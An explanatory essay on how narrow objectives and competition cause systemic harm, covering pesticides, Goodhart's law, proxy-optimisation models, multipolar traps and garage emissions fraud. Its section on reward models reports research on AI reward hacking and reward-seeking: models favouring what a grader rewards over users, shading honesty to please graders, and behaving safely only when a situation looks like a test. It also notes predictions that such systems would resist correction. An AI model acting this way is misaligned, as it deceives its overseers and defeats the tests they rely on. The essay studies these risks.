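# Technologies Optimised for a Narrow Objective Under Competition, and Their Systemic Side Effects

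## What the pattern is and how risk scholars describe it

Some technologies spread quickly because they do one measurable thing very well, while causing harm that builds up unmeasured. Farmers buy synthetic pesticides, for example, to kill insects, weeds and fungi, and judge them by the crop they save. Pesticides meet that standard, protecting harvests and letting farmers grow more food on the same land. They also harm the soil microbes that help plants take up nutrients, and they leave residues in food. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), an essay on the hidden harms of technology, cites tests from around the world that found pesticides in breast milk and infant formula. Farmers didn't intend this contamination, and crop yield records would not have revealed it.

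Cases like this tend to go through five steps:

1. A narrow objective. Someone sets out to raise one quantity, such as the crop saved per hectare, and leaves other things out of the account.
2. Competition that punishes caution. A farmer who stops spraying while the neighbours carry on may harvest less and earn less. Many farms would go out of business without pesticides.
3. Rapid spread. The product does its job, and rivals cannot afford to go without it, so most of them soon use it.
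4. Harm outside the measure. The damage falls on soil, wildlife or human health, and none of these appear in the figures by which buyers choose.
5. Late correction. The harm takes years to show and longer to trace. By then farms and food prices depend on the product.

Some harmful products, such as thalidomide, do not fit the pattern. Doctors in the 1960s prescribed the drug for morning sickness, and it killed thousands of babies and left many others with severe deformities. But the harm appeared quickly and could be traced to that one drug. Pesticide residues are much harder to deal with because people take in many chemicals at once. Regulators set a limit for each chemical separately, and according to the Consilience Project, no test can measure their combined effect.

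### Terms

An *objective* is the quantity that a person, firm or machine works to increase. If a government funds schools by their exam results, exam results become the schools' objective. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want, as exam results are for learning.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If a factory dumps its waste in a river to save money, the people downstream get the dirty water. A *systemic side effect* is an unintended effect that spreads through, or builds up in, a whole system such as a food supply, a market or the atmosphere. Each course of antibiotics, for example, treats one patient, but heavy use across a population breeds resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took the drug. Many externalities, such as the noise of a workshop, stay local and so never become systemic.

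An actor faces *competitive pressure* when it expects to lose money or position, or not to survive, if it is more careful than its rivals. A factory owner who pays for clean disposal while rivals dump their waste in the river has higher costs and may go out of business.

### Beyond accidents and misuse

Pesticides do much of their damage when they work as designed and farmers follow the instructions. This damage fits poorly into a common way of sorting technological risks, which is to ask whether somebody misused the technology or whether it went wrong by accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both questions cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed a third, "structural" perspective, which considers how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, and how those incentives in turn change the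 technology.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as a historical example. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped cause it. Train schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which left little room to wait even for governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, historians still dispute how much the railways contributed, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

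They suggest distinguishing a structural cause from accident or misuse by imagining that one person had behaved better. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have greatly reduced the danger, "accident" or "misuse" describes the case well enough. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

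The technology can influence the structure. Suppose AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines. A nuclear-armed state might then fear that it could no longer strike back after an attack, which would put it under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

The influence can also run the other way, as in a case Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving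 unit.

This is good evidence that competitive pressure can affect a single design decision. It is less clear that the case passes their own test, since particular people turned off that brake and more cautious people might have left it on. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah made the related point that "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Most real disasters probably involve a mix of carelessness, bad incentives and sometimes malice, so it seems more useful to ask how much the incentives contributed than to put each case in one category.

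Scholars also differ on whether competition causes AI risk or only amplifies it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursues something other than what people intended) and systemic risk (threats that no single actor intended and that emerge as AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems). It treats races between developers as a "risk amplifier", which makes harm of every kind more likely and more severe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that competition can itself be a cause. If competition only amplifies other faults, engineers can remove much of the danger by repairing those faults, but if it is a cause, the next team under the same pressure may turn the brake off again.

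### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

A structural cause can act slowly, which is relevant to how people picture the worst outcomes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI might lead to such an outcome.

The *decisive* hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events. In its best-known illustration, a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom popularised, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible eliminates humanity because humans might switch it off and their bodies contain usable material. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until one more shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate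 change, where each emission seems minor but the total effect may be irreversible.

On the decisive route, the trouble starts with one superintelligent system that can reach nearly every part of society, and events accelerate in one direction. On the accumulative route, many ordinary AI systems each cause local problems in some part of the economy, politics or the military. These problems make one another worse, and over time society becomes less able to repair itself.

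Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have eroded public trust, and household devices are easy for attackers to break into. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too occupied with domestic crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A less weakened society might have survived the same attack. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh assigns it no probability.

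Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that shocks spread fast, but not that a worldwide shock would be permanent, which the hypothesis also requires. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and leaves it to others to work out where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone does, it will be hard to say how close a society is to one.

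The distinction still changes what a government would do. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. For an accumulative one, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

### The broadest statement of the pattern

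Kasirzadeh writes about the worst that AI could do. *Development in Progress*, an essay by the Consilience Project, which publishes on risks to civilisation, argues much more broadly that the pattern is normal for modern technology. It says that societies measure progress by a narrow set of metrics, mainly economic and military growth, and that whatever these metrics omit is liable to suffer. Its main examples are leaded petrol and synthetic fertiliser. It describes climate change, the threat of nuclear war and the loss of species as unintended results of people solving other problems.

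According to the essay, the harm persists because companies that spend money on preventing side effects lose out to companies that do not. Law is supposed to remove that advantage, but technology now changes faster than legislators can understand it, and firms use some of their profits to lobby for weaker rules. By the time the damage from social media, one of the essay's examples, became clear, investors had put billions into the platforms and people had built their livelihoods on them.

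The Consilience Project therefore asks for a stricter definition of progress. A change should count only if those who make it look for its externalities and deal with them "as far as reasonably possible". It proposes four ways of doing this:

- *Prudent problem-solving* starts with the causes of a problem. Designers first try to remove the cause, then look for an existing technology they could adapt, and invent something new only if both fail.
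- *Yellow teaming* takes its name from red teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail. A yellow team assumes that the product will succeed and asks what else it will affect, including who gains power from it and how rivals will respond.
- *Precautionary regulation* would apply to the most dangerous technologies, among them AI and synthetic biology. Developers would have to show that a product is safe before they release it.
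- *Synergistic design* looks for solutions that meet several needs at once, such as farming methods that rebuild the soil while they produce food.

By the essay's reasoning, a firm that pays for a yellow team should lose to rivals that avoid the cost. The three voluntary methods therefore need the regulation to be in place first, unless careful design is cheaper.

A more serious problem is that the Consilience Project counts harms more carefully than benefits. For instance, it lists more than thirty harms that it links to synthetic fertiliser, but does not try to weigh their total against the food the fertiliser helps produce. It also disputes gains that good evidence supports.

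One of these is longer life. Adults now live much longer too, though the essay fairly stresses that much of the rise in life expectancy came from fewer infant deaths, and that early humans who survived childhood had a far better chance of growing old. In England and Wales, a five-year-old could expect to live to 55 in 1841 and can now expect to live to 82, according to Our World in Data's *It’s not just about child mortality, life expectancy increased at all ages* (2020). For a fifty-year-old, the figure rose from 71 to 83. The essay also argues that people spend many of the extra years ill or lonely, but mortality records cannot show whether this is true.

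The record on poverty is more mixed. The Consilience Project says it is unclear whether global poverty is falling at all. By the usual measure, though, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from about 60% in 1950 to about 10% today, as Mahler (2026) estimates for the World Bank in *Extreme Poverty*, with considerable uncertainty about the early decades. China accounts for only part of the fall. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, by the World Bank's count. The Consilience Project points out that roughly as many people are extremely poor now as in 1800, but the world's population is about eight times larger, so the share is much smaller.

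The essay is more convincing when it says that the choice of poverty line matters. The figures above use a line of $3 a day. The essay uses $6.85 and finds almost no reduction in poverty in thirty years. At $8.30 a day, 3.7 billion people were still poor in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025). Mahler projects that extreme poverty will rise to about 15% of the world's population by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths.

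None of this refutes the pattern, because a technology can leave most people better off and still do damage that its makers could have avoided. But the Consilience Project also says that harm is the norm for new technologies, and its collection of cases that went wrong does not establish that. Measuring how often technologies go wrong would require a list that also includes those that caused little trouble.

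### Three families of explanation

Scholars explain the pattern in three main ways. Some attribute it to the objective, arguing that optimising hard for an incomplete measure will damage what the measure leaves out, even without competitors. Others attribute it to competition, especially races between developers who would each prefer to be careful but expect to lose if they are. A third group attributes it to a growth drive in the system itself and treats particular objectives and rivalries as secondary. Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, calls this system the "superorganism".

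## How optimising a narrow measure damages what it leaves out

Pushing a measure too hard can damage what it leaves out, even without competition. The best-known version of this idea comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually refers to the broader claim that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people push it hard as a target. If exam results decide a school's funding, for example, teachers may start drilling pupils for the exam.

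*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a narrow measure can damage what it leaves out. In each, someone has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it.

- *Regressional*. Every imperfect proxy contains some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
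- *Extremal*. At extreme values, the proxy and the goal may no longer be related as they were in ordinary conditions. Suppose an engineer predicts storm damage from measured wind speed. Above the speeds its maker designed it for, the instrument may read too low, and the worst storms will then do more damage than the engineer expects.
- *Causal*. Acting on the proxy changes the relationship itself. A company might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then build so many in one area that they slow the wind and make the model wrong.
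- *Adversarial*. Other people respond with goals of their own. In a story that may be only a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. There were then more cobras than before.

The regressional variant is unavoidable but mild. Suppose a measure equals the goal plus an independent error, and the goal and the error are normally distributed with the same spread. A candidate who scores 10 points above average then has an expected true advantage of 5 points. A higher score still indicates a better candidate, and anyone who knows about the error can allow for it. According to *Embedded Agency*, the extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because the change may come suddenly as people optimise harder.

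These variants explain why a proxy stops being a good guide. Another model is needed to explain why optimising the proxy would deplete the things it omits.

### Omitted goods as a source of supply

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides such a model. A human cares about L attributes of the world and would like more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the human can have more of one only by giving up some of another. The human cannot change the world directly and leaves the job to a robot, which has a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot raises the proxy step by step for as long as it can. "Robot" here means any AI system, though the mathematics would apply equally well to a company or ministry with a fixed target.

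They prove in their first theorem that if the robot settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute has fallen to its lowest possible value. Suppose one had not. The robot could then lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. The robot takes resources from the omitted attributes because its objective gives them no other value, not because it is hostile towards them.

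In a simplified example, a small farm has 9 units of resources divided among yield, soil and water. The farm's true value is the three amounts multiplied together, but the farmer looks only at yield.

| Yield (the proxy) | Soil | Water | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising yield from 1 to 3 increases the farm's value from 16 to 27, so yield is at first a good proxy for value. Above 3, the farmer is overoptimising, because further increases in yield reduce the farm's value. At a yield of 5 the farm is still worth more than it was at the start, which might reassure the farmer. At 9 the farm has no soil or water left and is worth nothing, though someone who looked only at the yields would have seen steady improvement throughout.

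Chasing yield ruins the farmer partly because the farm needs some yield, some soil and some water. If the farm's value were the sum of the three amounts, every row of the table would be worth 9 and the farmer would lose nothing by chasing yield. The ruin also depends on how far soil and water can fall. If a law or a physical limit kept each of them at 2 or more, yield would stop at 5 and the farm would still be worth 20.

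Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises these conditions. The first is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states of the world with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead somewhere impossible or undesirable. The second is that the lowest possible value of at least one unmentioned attribute must be low enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed proxy that omits something will eventually bring utility down to u or below, however low u is and whatever algorithm the robot uses. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, a robot could fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy without keeping utility below u.

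Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the resources that this uses up:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is utility, C is the use of resources and sᵢ is the amount of the attribute. They prove that the set is compact if each sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and each additional unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. The farm meets these conditions if we take the logarithm of its value, which turns the product into a sum without changing how the allocations rank.

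The conclusion "eventually very bad" depends heavily on the floor, the lowest level to which an omitted good can fall. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, the loss is bad but not ruinous. A designer of a content platform cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only the first two in the proxy. Total utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares may add up to no more than 100. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls. If the proxy weights its two attributes equally, it reaches its maximum when each is about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a total utility of 14.1. Giving 5 to each of the four attributes would yield 20, so the designer loses about 30% of the possible utility. One has to study an omitted good, such as soil or a community,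 to know whether it could fall to a disastrous level.

### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy values its own attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The rule can also block useful trade-offs. On the farm, all 9 units are already in use, so a farmer who may not change soil or water cannot raise yield above 1 and never reaches the best allocation.

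The other remedy is for the human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This fails if the robot may waste resources, because it could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only as far as doing so raises the proxy. The human can then guarantee an improvement by putting the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and changing which ones it includes before the robot has altered the world too much.

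This rule gives sensible results on the farm. At the starting allocation of (1, 4, 4), an extra unit of yield would add 16 to the farm's value, before subtracting any loss of soil and water, while an extra unit of soil or water would add only 4, so yield is the right target. At (3, 3, 3), an extra unit of any of the three would add 9, so no trade is worth making and the farmer should stop. A farmer who had gone on to (5, 2, 2) would gain only 4 from another unit of yield but 10 from another unit of soil or water, and should change the target.

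Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. The farmer might first trade soil for yield while holding water at 4, reaching (2.5, 2.5, 4), with a value of 25. Trading water for yield in the next round gives (3.25, 2.5, 3.25), with a value of about 26.4, and further rounds bring the value closer to 27.

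In the model, revising the proxy often works only if the human can see the state of every attribute and judge how much each one matters. Real farmers may not know that their soil is degrading until years of damage have built up. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the human to react, and must not interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy. The model therefore gives a good reason to revise objectives often, but only when people have the information to do it well.

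### Why rare, large errors matter

A proxy can also go wrong through errors in measurement or prediction, and then a great deal depends on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure M that equals the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

The *tail* of a distribution describes how often extreme values occur. In a normal distribution, which has a light tail, an error more than five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Power laws have heavy tails. For instance, if the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², one error in 25 is larger than 5 and one in 10,000 is larger than 100.

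Suppose someone searches a million options and picks the one with the highest score. If the errors in the score have a light tail, no option can score very high through error alone, so the winner is probably good as well as lucky. If the errors have a much heavier tail than true quality does, a few options will have enormous errors, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. Its true quality may be no better than average. Searching ten million options instead would produce a higher score but probably not a better option.

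El-Mhamdi and Hoang found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the measure's errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. The correlation is negative because an option far above the rest owes nearly all of its score to error, while one that barely makes it into the top group may owe some of its score to real quality.

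Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to general-purpose AI. They distinguish three regimes. In the benign regime, the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful. In the weak regime, further optimisation becomes useless, and in the strong regime it does harm. They argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for AI, for two reasons. First, training never quite achieves its objective, because models have limited capacity and learn from limited data, and training stops before reaching the optimum. Second, the objective is only a rough version of what the developers want. The resulting errors can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves unconstrained, so they seem unlikely to have a light tail.

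Developers cannot write down their true goal as a formula, so they cannot measure the tail of the error distribution or locate the breaking point in advance. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers must limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. The researchers also expect capable systems past the breaking point to resist correction, but this prediction depends on further assumptions about how such systems would behave.

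I would put less weight on the conclusion than on the warning.

The warning is better supported than the proposed remedy. Mathematicians have proved the results for particular families of distributions, but extending them to AI training is only plausible, since nobody has measured the relevant tails. It is also unclear where developers should set a limit if they don't know where the danger begins. They may still notice the breaking point as they approach it, provided they can check the true goal independently of the proxy.

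### From reward models to reward-seeking

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In an early experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when this goes too far. To check the results without collecting a very large number of human ratings, they treated the scores of one "gold" reward model as the truth. They then trained other reward models to imitate it and optimised answers against these proxies.

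As they optimised harder, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving. One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the gold score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The gold score generally fell less with larger proxy reward models. The farm's value also rises, peaks and then falls as yield increases, and this experiment had no competitors either.

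Gao and colleagues noted, as an example, that if informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better. They did not expect adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do so.

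Models have since become much more capable, and training versions of several leading ones reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. A *grader* is whatever scores a model's work, such as a program, another model or a person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. Apparently stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

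Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call it *reward-seeking* when a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It differs from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) illustrates the difference with an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game. The boat went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the system had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a model that decides against cheating on a programming test only because it expects a grader to catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its designers hoped.

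*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. Many of them involve reward hacking, in which a system meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. In one, a system playing a video game sought out in-game drug-induced hallucinations that made it appear to succeed. Dharna and colleagues selected the cases, so the collection shows that such behaviour occurs in many kinds of AI, but not how often.

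Reward-seeking is harder to detect, since a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its user may do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models conflicting beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, according to which graders reward one style of programming and another authority prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style:

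grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style) − (rate when the other authority prefers it)

The two authorities were the grader and either the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured.

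They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. The run used *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, even against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

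The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that the task required it. The late version of o3 was much more influenced than the early version by what it believed the grader rewarded when it chose whether to behave honestly. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. The worry is that a model may pass an honesty test only because it believes the grader rewards honesty.

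It is less clear how general the trend is, since reinforcement learning evidently does not always make a model more reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper also tests the framework across different training pipelines and models.

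*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. One plausible reason is that a trick that exploits one badly designed task may not work on the next, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. Even if a model is very unlikely to reason about reward at the start, sufficiently varied training can make such reasoning dominant by the end. If this is right, developers face a trade-off, because they also use varied training to make models more broadly capable.

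Good traits can spread too. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to reward beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. Much therefore depends on what developers reward, but they may struggle to tell from ordinary performance scores whether training has gone wrong. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, their ordinary scores stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common.

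### When a proxy does little harm

People use incomplete measures all the time, usually without disaster, partly because they tend to optimise lightly. An employer who uses a test to choose among five applicants is unlikely to find one whose score is almost entirely error, and the farmer who raises yield from 1 to 3 benefits. The risk grows as someone searches more options or gains more power to change the world to suit the measure. A measure that has worked well for years may therefore fail when a much stronger optimiser starts to use it.

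Small measurement errors are also fairly safe, even under strong optimisation. Someone who uses a kitchen scale accurate to within a few grams to find the heaviest of a thousand pumpkins will pick the heaviest or one that weighs almost as much. Larger errors matter less when the options differ enormously. If a few drugs work a hundred times better than the rest, researchers will probably find a good one even with a crude test.

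A measure may also omit things that do not compete with it for resources. If the farmer found a seed that produced more food from the same soil and water, yield could rise without any loss elsewhere. A connection can be easy to miss, though, if it appears only at a larger scale. A single windmill has little effect on the wind that reaches other windmills, but hundreds may have a large effect.

Finally, people can revise the measure as they learn what it is damaging. This is probably the most useful safeguard in practice, since nobody has to foresee every harm. But the human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can change the proxy or switch the robot off without penalty, whereas a farmer who stops maximising yield while neighbouring farmers continue may go out of business.

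## How competition removes the room to protect anything else

*Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, collects more than a dozen cases like that of the farmer who cannot afford to be more careful than the neighbours. He calls these *multipolar traps*, in which each of many actors does what benefits it individually, but all end up worse off and none can stop alone.

The traps share a mechanism. People compete for one thing, such as sales, and somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the trade gain an advantage over those who refuse. Once all the remaining competitors have made it, none of them is ahead, and they have all lost what they gave up. One of Alexander's examples is a garment maker who would like to pay higher wages but would have to raise prices, and would then lose customers to cheaper rivals. The rivals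 may want to pay more too, but none of them dares to go first without a guarantee that the others will follow.

### Imitation and selection

Competitors sometimes imitate each other deliberately. A manager sees a rival lower its standards, works out what the company would lose by not doing the same, and follows. But standards can also fall through selection, even if no one changes their behaviour, because careless competitors grow while careful ones shrink.

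Alexander illustrates selection with rats on an island that has run out of spare food. Some groups of rats stop making art and spend the time looking for food. Slightly fewer of them starve in each generation, so they leave more descendants than the artists do. Their share of the population grows until no rat makes art, even though the other groups never chose to stop.

Selection can be slow. Suppose farms that neglect their soil produce 1% of a country's crop and expand by 10% a year, while careful farms expand by 2%. The careless farms would take about 61 years to reach half the crop if no farmer switched methods. If careful farmers copied them, the same change could take a few seasons.

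Which remedies work depends on whether managers are copying their rivals or competition is selecting among firms. Managers who copy their rivals will also respond to a new rule once they believe inspectors will enforce it. Appeals to conscience do little against selection, because the firms that listen shrink. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the same person or firm behaves differently when it has more rivals. The distinction may matter more for AI systems, which people can copy or abandon much faster than they can open or close a farm.

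### Two farms on one lake

An example adapted from one of Alexander's shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two fish farms share a lake. Each can either pay for a filter that cleans its waste or let the waste spread through the water. The table gives their yearly profits, with farm A's first.

| | B filters | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | 6 and 6 | 2 and 9 |
| A skips | 9 and 2 | 4 and 4 |

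If B filters, A earns 9 by skipping and 6 by filtering. If B skips, A earns 4 by skipping and 2 by filtering. A therefore earns more by skipping, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both farms skip and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both filtered. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A fine of 5 for skipping reverses the result. If B filters, A now earns only 4 by skipping, against 6 by filtering. If B skips, A loses 1 by skipping and earns 2 by filtering. Both farms therefore filter, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 3 would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only half, a fine of 5 would cost a farm 2.5 on average, and a farm whose neighbour filters would again earn more by skipping.

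The farms might also manage without a fine if they expect to share the lake for many years. Suppose each farm filters until the other skips, then never filters again. A farm that breaks the arrangement gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Keeping to it pays if the owner values next year's profit at least 60% as much as this year's. This can work between two neighbours who watch each other, but it is much harder with hundreds of farms, because a farm that stops filtering to punish one polluter also harms everyone else.

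Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that making them 95% selfish would go a long way. If that means owners give their neighbour's profit 5% of the weight of their own, it would not be enough on this lake. An owner whose neighbour filters gains 3 by skipping and reduces the neighbour's profit by 4, so the owner would have to value the neighbour's profit at three quarters of their own before filtering. A little goodwill achieves more when skipping harms many people. If it also did 100 units of damage to a town that drinks from the lake, an owner who gave the town's losses a weight of 5% would count them as 5, which is more than the 3 gained by skipping, and would filter.

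Now suppose one company buys both farms. It earns 12 if both filter, 11 if only one does and 8 if neither does, so it installs both filters even without a fine. The merger ends the harm the farms did to each other.

A monopolist that cares only about profit would not protect outsiders. For example, a fish company's waste might flow downstream and harm a town but not the company's own fish. A filter would cost the company 3, and it bears none of the damage, so it skips the filter. Since the company has no rivals, the pollution results from the externality rather than from competition.

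A monopolist has more room to behave well, though, because a company that earns 12 can spend 3 on a filter for the town and stay in business. A farm that earns 2 while its rival earns 9 may go out of business before others can follow its example.

### Evidence from garages and laboratories

When a garage passes a car that should fail its emissions test, the garage and the driver both gain, and the people who breathe the exhaust are harmed. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million emissions tests conducted by 11,423 licensed garages and other private facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can compete by being lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands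 of dollars a year.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in a car's chance of passing, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars fail, this is slightly more than one extra pass for every hundred failures.

Garages with many others nearby might pass more cars for reasons other than competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should make no difference. Some facilities, such as those run by a police department or a university, test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby, and pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages, did not either.

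The pattern also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer shortly before a test, but the computer's monitors then show as "not ready" until someone has driven the car for a while. New York accepted two "not ready" monitors in cars from 2000 or earlier but only one in newer cars, which made the trick harder to use on the newer cars. The effect of competition appeared almost entirely in the older cars.

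New garages responded to nearby rivals several times as strongly as established ones. They had good reason to, since 40% closed within a year and another 34% in the year after. Bennett and colleagues estimate that garages would have given at least 39,000 fewer passes over the four years if none had a rival within 0.2 miles. They acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect, because competitors were not randomly assigned, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of these comparisons.

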